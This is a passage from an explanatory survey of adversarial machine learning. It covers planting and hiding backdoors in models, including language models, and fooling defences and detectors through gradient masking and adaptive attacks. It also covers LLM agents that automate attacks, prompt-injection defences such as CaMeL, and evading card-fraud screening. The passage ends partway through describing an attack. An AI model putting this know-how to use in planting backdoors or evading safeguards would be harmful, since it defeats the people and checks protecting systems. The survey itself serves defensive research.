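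These results show how little it takes to plant a backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the safety training that models get before release. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that triggers a more complex one might need more documents.

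### How the two attacks compare

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. The attacker has to poison the training set and later get the trigger into an input. As an exception, NIST says an attacker who controls the training program's source code can plant the backdoor through the code instead.

| | Evasion attack | Backdoor |
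|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before the model is in use, and again when presenting the trigger |
| Access needed | The input, plus knowledge of the model, queries or a surrogate | The training data, training code or parameters, plus the input |
| Origin of the weakness | Ordinary training produces it and the attacker finds it | The attacker plants it |
| Would a clean copy of the model also fail? | Often, because many adversarial examples transfer | Usually not |

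Gu and colleagues' road signs illustrate the last row. In one test, the trigger, a yellow square, was meant to cause any wrong label. Adding it lowered the clean detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, while the backdoored detector labeled only 1.3% of the altered signs correctly. In principle, a user could therefore train a clean copy and see whether the same input fools it. But someone who pays for training usually can't afford to do it again, and an input that fools only one of the two models might be an adversarial example that doesn't transfer rather than a backdoor trigger.

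### Triggers that nobody planted

Some evasion attacks use a single pattern that works on many inputs, as a backdoor's trigger does. Examples include universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that changed a classifier's answers on most photographs, the "toaster" patch, and the text strings that Wallace and colleagues called universal triggers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) overlooks these cases when it distinguishes the two attacks by saying that an adversarial change works on only one image, while a trigger works on any. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) treats a backdoor's trigger as a universal perturbation for which the attacker has prepared the model. On this view, the difference is in the model's history, which someone who receives only the finished model can't see.

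This makes it difficult to find backdoors by searching for triggers. Neural Cleanse takes each label in turn and looks for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to images of everything else. It applies a candidate patch to an image x as follows:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Here Δ is a pattern of colours, and m is a mask that determines how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The search produces one candidate trigger per label. If nine labels need patches of 60 to 90 pixels and the tenth needs only 8, the method reports a backdoor for the tenth.

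The search finds a candidate trigger for every label, whether or not anyone has tampered with the model. The method therefore relies on planted triggers being much smaller than natural ones. A clean model could cause a false alarm if one label happens to be easy to reach, and a backdoor with a large trigger could go undetected. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) that such methods also miss triggers that aren't fixed patterns of pixels, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

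NIST cites a more general result that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack. For example, if every photograph of a boat in a training set carries the same photographer's watermark, a classifier may learn to label any image with that watermark a boat. It would learn the same rule whether an attacker or the photographer added the watermarks.

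A defender who only wants a reliable model may not need to know which happened, because retraining the model on correctly labeled images that carry the recovered trigger teaches it to ignore the pattern in either case.

### Attacking the input and the model together

An attacker who supplies the model can also design the input and the tampering to suit each other. Pang and colleagues combined the two attacks in one problem:

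minimise over x and θ: L(x; θ) + λ · (change to the input) + ν · (effect on other inputs)

L is the loss for the attacker's chosen label, θ is the model's parameters, and λ and ν set the weight of each side effect. The attack is an ordinary evasion attack if θ is fixed and a poisoning attack if the input x is fixed. It is a backdoor attack if the attacker adds the same change to every input and wants the same wrong label each time. The method alternates between adjusting the input with projected gradient descent and retraining the model on the result.

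Pang and colleagues tested evasion and poisoning separately and together on a classifier of skin lesions. When evasion was limited to 20% of the pixel change it would need to succeed alone, the classifier's average confidence in the attacker's chosen label was about 0.25. When poisoning was limited to 20% of its usual effect on other images, the confidence was about 0.4. Combining the two under the same limits raised it above 0.8. After adversarial training, in which the defender retrains the classifier on adversarial examples, the joint attack still succeeded almost 80% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded less than 40% of the time, even with pixel changes up to 30 times larger.

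Adversarial training can make a model easier to backdoor. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020), Weng, Lee and Wu added a small patch to 5% of the training images, all from the class the trigger was meant to produce, so every label remained correct. The table shows how often the trigger later worked on images of other classes.

| Images | After ordinary training | After adversarial training |
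|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

Weng and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes a model rely less on fragile patterns and more on conspicuous ones, such as the patch, which always appears with the same label. This explanation fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples, but it fits less well with another of Weng's results. When the trigger removed the blue from a small region of the image, adversarial training raised its success rate on CIFAR-10 from 33.5% to 72.4%, even though the trigger was a fragile pattern.

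The title of Weng's paper is broader than its experiments support. In its published meta-review, NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, suggested the narrower claim that robust models are more likely to pick up triggers consistent with an image's class. Weng's figures support this narrower claim. When the attacker could also change the labels, the patch already worked at least 98% of the time after ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so adversarial training had little room to make the attack more successful. Gao, Wu and colleagues, in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, add that the result depends on the type and size of the perturbations used in training.

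### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a buyer could ever rule out a backdoor by examining the finished model. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a service that tells them which small details to change in order to guarantee approval. The argument that the bank can't detect this runs as follows:

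1. Suppose that some training method always produces robust classifiers, which have no adversarial examples within a given budget.
2. A dishonest trainer can produce a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example within that budget, along with a secret key for finding it.
3. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from one that the honest method produced.
4. Any efficient test that passes the robust classifiers must therefore pass the backdoored ones almost as often.

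"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The first premise is hypothetical. Goldwasser and colleagues support the other two with constructions whose security depends on cryptographic assumptions.

A trainer can use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can forge a signature without the private key. The trainer adds a component to the classifier that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. This requires only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist.

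A tester who can only query the classifier has no practical chance of finding an input that triggers this backdoor. Even someone who reads all the parameters can't construct one, though they might notice the component that checks signatures. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help anyone forge a new one. Further training by gradient descent may not remove the backdoor, because the trainer can build the network so that this training doesn't change its parameters.

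The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple network of this form:

h(x) = sign( w₁ · cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ · cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ)) )

The trainer draws the g and b values at random and learns only the weights w. A dishonest trainer instead draws the g values from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction k for which every gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by half a cycle. This reverses the sign of each cosine, and so of the whole sum, which flips the classifier's answer.

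To detect the tampering, a tester would have to distinguish these g values from truly random ones. This is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), a problem that much post-quantum cryptography relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a network with one layer of ReLU units, a standard component of neural networks. Its security depends on how hard it is to find a group of nodes, all connected to one another, hidden in a large random graph. An efficient algorithm for either problem would remove the corresponding guarantee.

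These backdoors also need much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. In d dimensions, the secret change is about d^ε in size, where ε is a small exponent and not the budget, compared with about √d for natural examples. With d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 2.5 compared with 100, ignoring constant factors. However, the attacker adds the same key k every time, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out k and reuse it.

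### What a buyer can still do

The proofs for backdoors hidden from full inspection cover networks with one hidden layer and a random first stage, so they don't show that every deep network could contain one. Where such a backdoor is possible, it also limits certificates of robustness. A valid certificate proves that no small change to an input alters the answer, so none can exist for an input that has an adversarial example. Because an efficient certification method can't tell a backdoored classifier from a robust one, it must also fail on nearly all robust classifiers, and their buyers would have no way to confirm that they are robust.

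The seller in the second construction tampers only with the random numbers, so the buyer can't rule out a backdoor by checking that the seller ran the agreed program on the agreed data. The buyer would also have to supply the random numbers or verify how the seller generated them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works when the buyer lacks only computing power. It is much harder when the buyer also relies on the seller to decide how to train the model.

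Backdoors planted only through poisoned labels are easier to defend against, at least in theory. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that they can't have cryptographic protection. If a training procedure can teach a model to recognise triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn to recognise them too. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

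The proof assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which may be the hardest thing to obtain. It also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the random numbers, as Goldwasser's do, or who write the parameters directly, as in a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that Kaneko cites.

A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the classifier's answers over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Two inputs that are close together then get nearly the same average, whatever the trainer has hidden in the model. The noise has to be much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. A trainer who knows how much noise the buyer will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

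In 2025 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two other researchers developed a different approach in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, which uses what the defender knows about the correct answers. Suppose that the true answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term, and r is a random input. Then

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender queries the model on x + r and r instead of x, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither query is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does. The defence works only if the correct answers follow, at least approximately, a rule that lets the answer for x be recovered this way, and nobody knows of such a rule for labelling photographs.

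## Which defences work, and how can anyone tell?

Researchers who propose a defence usually attack it themselves and report its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the attack. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. A high score may reflect a weak attack rather than a model that resists small changes to its input, as has been the case for many published defences.

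### Gradient masking

Most strong attacks on images follow the gradient, so a defence can appear to work by making the gradient useless, an effect called gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Values of 0.43 and 0.44 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect, the computed gradient is zero, and projected gradient descent (PGD) never moves from its starting point. But an attacker can still fool the classifier with the right combination of changes that cross a rounding threshold, such as raising 0.44 to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5.

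Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that one leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, which came in three kinds, and the researchers found a way around each kind:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as with rounding. The attack runs the real defence forwards, but when it computes the gradient it swaps the troublesome step for a smooth approximation. If the step barely changes the image, the attack can treat it as doing nothing at all.
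- Stochastic gradients come from defences that randomly alter the image or the network. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws, as Athalye had done for the 3D-printed turtle.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs the image through a long chain of computation before classifying it. The attack searches only among images that this chain would leave as they are, so it can skip the chain.

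The table gives each classifier's accuracy under the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| What the defence does | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes each pixel value as a row of on/off digits | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Transforms the image, for example by compressing it | ImageNet | 0% |
| Looks for statistical signs of an adversarial example | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
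| Randomly switches off parts of the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Randomly resizes and pads the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Moves the image towards more typical ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Substitutes the nearest image that a generator network can produce | MNIST | 55% |
| Trains on adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Trains partly on adversarial examples made for an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

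The last two defences did not mask gradients. The 55% figure is for the one masking defence that the new attacks overcame only partly. Athalye and colleagues argue that even its accuracy is 0% in principle, and that imperfections in the generator network hindered the best attack.

They also list signs that masked gradients have affected a test. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, or random guessing may find errors that the gradient search misses. None of this should happen if the stronger attack is working, since anyone able to run it could also run the weaker one. Success should also rise with the budget, which it didn't in the targeted attack on Phi-3.5-Vision, and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited. An evaluation can show none of these signs and still use a poor attack.

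### Attacks built for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed using knowledge of how the target's defence works. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, almost no papers on defences used adaptive attacks to test them in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. To see whether the better testing had produced better defences, the researchers attacked 13 defences from leading conferences again. The new attacks substantially lowered the accuracy of all 13 defended models, and most were no more accurate under attack than a baseline model.

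Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break these defences. In many cases, the researchers who proposed a defence had tested it with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had maximised a loss that poorly reflected whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have failed. For example, a defence may reject any image that produces unusual values inside the network. An attack that only raises the score of a wrong label tends to produce such values, and the defence then rejects the image. Tramèr and colleagues found it more effective to alter the image until its internal values matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The classifier then gives the wrong label, and the detector does not flag the image.

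Another defence kept only the k largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image altered which outputs were kept, so the gradient changed abruptly and could not guide an attack. An attack that searched using only the model's scores at many nearby points worked better than one that used backpropagation.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences partly to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not estimate how often defences fail. But each defence had passed peer review, and almost all had passed some form of adaptive test. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken every defence.

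### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A fixed test can still catch many weak claims. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without the user having to choose their settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest successful change, and the last, Square Attack, needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail.

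The second version of PGD uses a loss that resists a simple kind of masking. Suppose a network's three highest scores are 9 for "panda", 6.5 for "gibbon" and 4 for "lemur". If a defence multiplies every score by 100, no label changes, but the probability of "gibbon" falls to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the usual loss gives the attack no slope to follow. Croce and Hein's loss instead divides the gap between the first two scores by the gap between the first and third, which gives (9 − 6.5) / (9 − 4) = 0.5 before and after the multiplication.

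AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of more than 50 published models, often by more than 10 percentage points. It became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce and others started in 2020. Because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, RobustBench generally leaves out defences that would make its results unreliable, such as those that use randomness at test time or have gradients of zero. RobustBench can also replace a model's AutoAttack score if someone finds a stronger attack. Its scores are therefore comparable, though each is only an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy.

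### Can language models do the testing?

An agent that could read a defence's code and write an attack on it would make adaptive testing much less work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measured how close language models had come to doing this. Each agent received the code of a published image defence and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions within a standard budget (8/255 for photographs). A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half its normal level, so a fall from 90% to 50% did not count.

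The researchers collected defences by filtering more than 600,000 papers down to 211 suitable ones with public code. They could get the code from only 46 of these to run, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences that a training course had rewritten to be easy to read.

| Attacker | Course exercises broken | Published code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
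| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

An earlier version of the work, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), shows where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 implementations running in the required form and obtained a gradient from 22. It then made a one-step attack work on 13 and a many-step attack on 11. Most failures therefore happened before the attack itself began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain. The agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, which is the part of the job that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed human judgement.

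All of these models are now obsolete, and trouble with old software is little indication of how strong a defence is, so 37% is probably a poor guide to what current agents can do. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that searched for better attack algorithms instead of attacking one defence at a time. The white-box attacks they discovered for language models outperformed more than 30 existing methods on tests of jailbreaks and prompt injection. The agents had a numerical score to improve, and agents attacking a new defence could likewise use the number of inputs that the model still gets right. The claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks now looks too strong, but an agent's failure to break a defence is still weak evidence that the defence holds.

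### Defences for CLIP that the attacker doesn't know about

Some defences leave the trained model unchanged and act on each image as it arrives. Several recent ones protect CLIP, an openly released model that matches pictures with captions. *Beyond False Stability* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, June 2026) reports that strong random noise moves the embedding of an adversarial image further than that of an ordinary one. Its defence adds noise of up to 24/255 to each image and measures how far the embedding drifts. If the drift exceeds 0.85, it passes the image to an existing defence. Otherwise, CLIP classifies the image as usual.

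They paired this check with three existing defences. TTC adds its own perturbation, which pushes the image's embedding away from where the attack put it. AOM averages the embeddings of several noisy copies of the image, then moves the image's embedding towards and past that average. The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets under a 100-step PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

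| Defence | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 0.01% |
| TTC with its original check | 61.7% | 69.7% |
| TTC with the drift check | 73.2% | 69.6% |
| AOM with the drift check | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| R-TPT, plus TTC with the drift check | 74.1% | 72.2% |

Malik and colleagues computed every adversarial image on CLIP without any defence, so the scores measure how well the system recovers from an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call this realistic because anyone can download CLIP, while a company can keep its defence private. That is true of some attackers, but others could query the defended system and train a surrogate on its answers, or run a black-box attack on the whole system.

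Malik and colleagues also argue that the assumption is appropriate because the check only detects attacks and does not alter the image. This argument is weaker. An attacker who knew about the check could maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ · max(0, drift(x + δ) − 0.85)

where the second term penalises any drift above the cutoff and λ sets the size of the penalty. If the search succeeds against TTC or AOM with the drift check, the image goes straight to undefended CLIP, which PGD fools almost every time. Such a search might not find a suitable image within 4/255. The paper tries four attack methods but reports none designed to keep the drift low, so its scores can't settle the matter.

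Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, describe a second defence for CLIP. They make 31 transformed copies of each image, find the average direction in which the embedding shifts, and move the embedding 2.5 times as far in that direction if the copies agree closely. On one version of CLIP, accuracy was 67.8% on ordinary images and 93.8% on attacked ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, and the 93.8% must be an overestimate.

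The explanation is that the attack pushed every image away from its true label, including images that CLIP had already misclassified, and the defence recovered that label by reversing the push. A sensible attacker would leave alone any image that the model already misclassified. When Liu and colleagues used CLIP's own predictions as the labels instead, accuracy under attack was 66.8%, compared with 67.5% on ordinary images from the same six datasets. That is still impressive, but again the attacker was unaware of the defence.

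Even against attackers unaware of the defence, scores vary greatly from paper to paper. For TTC on the same size of CLIP model, Malik and colleagues report 69.7% accuracy, while Jang, Seo and colleagues report 4.3% in *T-VSS* (2026). Both used 100-step PGD with a budget of 4/255, but the models' trained weights and the defence's settings differed. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) points out that developers usually tune such defences for a narrow range of budgets, although nobody knows the attacker's budget in advance.

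A few papers test attackers who know the defence. *ATAC* (2025) reports some robustness against adaptive attacks on CLIP. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) blur each image slightly, then shift, rotate or resize it at random before passing it to a vision-language model. On LLaVA-1.5, with an attack budget of 4/255, this raised accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 10.9% to 42.4% when the attacker ignored the defence. They then tested an attack that accounted for the defence by computing gradients through it and averaging them over random settings. Accuracy fell, and generally fell further as they averaged over more settings, but it stayed above the undefended level. The defence is therefore partly effective, and the lower figures are the ones to compare with other systems.

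### Adversarial training

The defence that held up best in Athalye's tests was the one that trains on adversarial examples. In its standard form, which Mądry and colleagues set out in 2017, adversarial training solves

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The inner part is the attacker's problem from the start of this report, and the outer part is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the worst version of each image instead of the original. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current model, updates the parameters to lower the loss on the results, and moves on to the next batch. The examples have to be new each time because the model keeps changing.

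Adversarial training is slow. Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with seven-step PGD takes roughly eight times as long as ordinary training. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences that combined adversarial training with another technique were less robust than adversarial training alone. When the other technique interferes with the search for adversarial examples, the model trains on weak ones and doesn't learn to resist better attacks.

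Adversarial training mostly protects a model against the kind of change used in training. Athalye and colleagues note that a model trained only on L∞ adversarial examples has limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. The training objective also doesn't cover stickers or rotated pictures.

Robust accuracy has improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for Mądry's model, and AutoAttack later lowered this to 44%. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues set a record of 73.7% under AutoAttack with a much larger network and a very large set of computer-generated training images. They estimated that accuracy would level off at around 90% with further scaling. Their small test suggested that human accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the altered images no longer match their original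 labels. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is half as large, a model that Chang Liu and colleagues trained in 2023 reached 59.6%.

### Does robustness cost ordinary accuracy?

Adversarial training usually makes models less accurate on unaltered images. In an extreme case from Liu and colleagues' tests of CLIP, an adversarial training method called TeCoA raised average accuracy under a 4/255 attack from 0% to 11.4% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 63.7% to 32.8%.

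Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues used a simple example in 2018 to argue that some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Many weak features each equal a small multiple ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on that average.

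An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, and the average of those features then has the right sign only 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, a classifier with an error rate of d on ordinary inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most d × 0.95 / 0.05. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack.

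A method called TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets the trainer choose a point on this scale. It splits the objective into two parts:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first part rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second penalises any change in the model's answer within the budget, whether or not the answer is right. D measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. On CIFAR-10, with β = 1, accuracy was 88.6% on ordinary images and 49.1% under 20-step PGD. Raising β to 6 lowered ordinary accuracy to 84.9% and raised accuracy under PGD to 56.6%.

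Neither result shows that classifiers of photographs must trade accuracy for robustness. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels differed by about 0.21 in L∞ distance, nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. A classifier that gives every image the label of its nearest training example would therefore label all the training images correctly, even after any change within that budget. They blamed the trade-off on training methods that fail to find such a rule that also generalises to new images.

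Their argument shows that the classes, unlike those in Tsipras's example, don't overlap, but not that anyone can learn the right rule from the available data. Schmidt and colleagues' work on sample sizes suggests this may be difficult. The record model of 2024 classified 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95% for the conventionally trained network in Athalye's tests. More data and larger networks have evidently closed much of the gap on these small images, so most of the accuracy loss seen in 2018 was not inevitable.

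### Certified robustness

Because a certificate of robustness is a proof about every change within a stated budget, no future attack can overturn it. The method that works best on large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put into its usual form in 2019. It classifies many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common label. Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "panda", where p is more than one half. The size of change that this vote can withstand follows in four steps:

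1. An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The vote changes only if the share labelled "panda" can fall to one half.
2. The share falls most if the "panda" region has a flat boundary at right angles to δ and the attacker pushes the cloud straight across it. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other region with the same starting share loses more.
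3. In that direction the noise is an ordinary bell curve. For a share p of the copies to lie on the "panda" side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations.
4. After the move, the distance left is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖. The share stays above one half as long as this is positive.

The certified radius, in L2 distance, is therefore

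R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a colour photograph, that is a change of less than half a brightness level per value. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 change of √150,528 × 8/255 ≈ 12.2, about 19 times as large.

The radius grows slowly as more of the noisy copies receive the same label. Even if all of 100,000 copies do, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is only 1.9. Reaching 12.2 with the same number of copies would take noise with a standard deviation of 3.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make any picture unrecognisable. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet photographs as correctly classified under any L2 change below 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the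 noise before classification.

Other methods certify L∞ budgets by computing the range of values each unit in the network can take. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.2 and 0.4, its output lies between 0.4 and 1.0. But a and b may depend on the same pixels and never reach those extremes together, so the computed range is too wide, and the excess grows from layer to layer. By 2023, networks trained to keep the ranges narrow had certified accuracies of only about 35% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, well below what adversarially trained models score under the strongest known attacks.

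A certificate also covers only changes within its own budget. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which exceeds that budget with changes people still don't notice. The model then gives the altered image a wrong label and a certificate. The proof is correct, but it shows only that the label is stable near the image the model received, not that the label is right or the image is genuine.

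### Cleaning the input

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model, much as text normalisation undoes typos. The simplest versions compress the image, reduce the number of colours or smooth neighbouring pixels. These were among the defences whose accuracy fell to 0% in Athalye's tests. They disrupt perturbations designed without accounting for them, but an attacker can include the cleaning step when searching for a perturbation.

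Later versions use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The defence adds enough noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the diffusion model to turn the result back into a clean picture. Weili Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 for such a method in 2022. The noise is random and the cleaning takes many steps, both of which are on Athalye's list of reasons that gradients can be hard to compute. In 2023 Minjong Lee and Dongwoo Kim used a better approximation of the gradient, averaged over random draws, and lowered the figure to about 47%. The classifier had received no adversarial training, so that is still a gain over no defence. But cleaning each image takes many runs of a large model, which may be too slow for a system that has to respond quickly.

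### Separating instructions from data in language models

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which normally reach the model as one sequence of tokens. In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed marking untrusted text, for instance by putting a special character between its words, so that the model can identify its source. The same year, OpenAI researchers trained a model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and both priority over any in a retrieved document. These methods lower the success rate of known attacks, but they still rely on the model to handle untrusted text correctly, and a newly worded attack may succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks defeated most of the language-model defences it tested.

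A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built a system of this kind, called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's last email:

1. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: find Bob's last email, extract an address from it, send the report there.
2. A second model reads the email and returns an address. It can't call any tools, so an instruction hidden in the email has nothing to act on.
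3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from. Before it sends the report, it checks a rule, such as whether this report may go to an address taken from an email.

A hidden instruction can't add a step to the program, but it can still make the second model return the wrong address, so the protection depends on the rules in the last step. On a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Part of the difference comes from tasks where the agent has to read a document before it can know what to do next, which the separation makes harder. The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not what the model writes. In a survey of 20 years of research on these attacks, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) still list certified robustness for language among the field's gaps.

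For agents, the number of legitimate tasks completed matters as much as ordinary accuracy does for image classifiers, because an agent that refuses every action has an attack success rate of zero. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defence that steps in when an agent is about to act, describes this problem in a competing defence called StackOne. Under adaptive attacks, StackOne rejected more sequences of tool calls, so fewer attacks succeeded but the agent also completed less legitimate work. *APEX* reports an attack success rate of zero for its own defence on two benchmarks, with most legitimate work still completed. On a third benchmark, it omits the results of one adaptive attack because that attack hardly improved on the original ones. The researchers acknowledge that this observation applies only to the attack and model they tried, and that a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks.

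## Can fraud detectors be evaded?

Banks screen card payments automatically because frauds are too rare for staff to find by hand. In one public set of 284,807 European card payments from September 2013, only 492 (0.17%) were fraudulent. People with stolen cards gain money when the screening fails, so they always have a reason to look for payments it will accept.

### How a card-fraud system works

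Each payment comes with raw features, such as the amount, the card's brand and the merchant's country. The system also uses identifiers for the card and the merchant's terminal to look up their earlier payments and compute aggregated features, such as the card's average spending over the past week. Hand-written rules and a trained model use both kinds of feature to flag the most suspicious payments for a small team of investigators.

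Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, explain how fraud detection changes the attacker's problem. Nobody looks at most payments, so a fraudster doesn't need to hide changes from people. The fraudster often has no original payment to stay close to either, because they choose the amount and the merchant. But they can't change the card's history, and usually can't see it.

Testing a fraud detector is also riskier than testing an image classifier, because every query is a real payment and the fraudster may lose the card if it is refused. Banks retrain their models as spending habits change, so a pattern that works today may soon fail. The fraudster therefore has to balance trying new kinds of payment against repeating those that have worked.

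Lunghi and colleagues assume a fraudster who knows how the system computes its features but doesn't know the model's parameters. Earlier attacks on bank detectors assumed that the fraudster could see past payments through malware on the victim's device. Getting malware onto a device is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, so the weaker assumption seems closer to ordinary fraud. According to earlier research that Lunghi and colleagues cite, most fraudsters don't seem to adapt their first payment with a newly stolen card to its owner's habits.

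### Learning from refused payments

FRAUD-RLA, their attack, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It divides a payment's features into those the attacker controls, those the attacker can see but not change, and those the attacker can do neither with. Each round runs as follows:

1. The simulation supplies a new card and shows the attacker its visible features.
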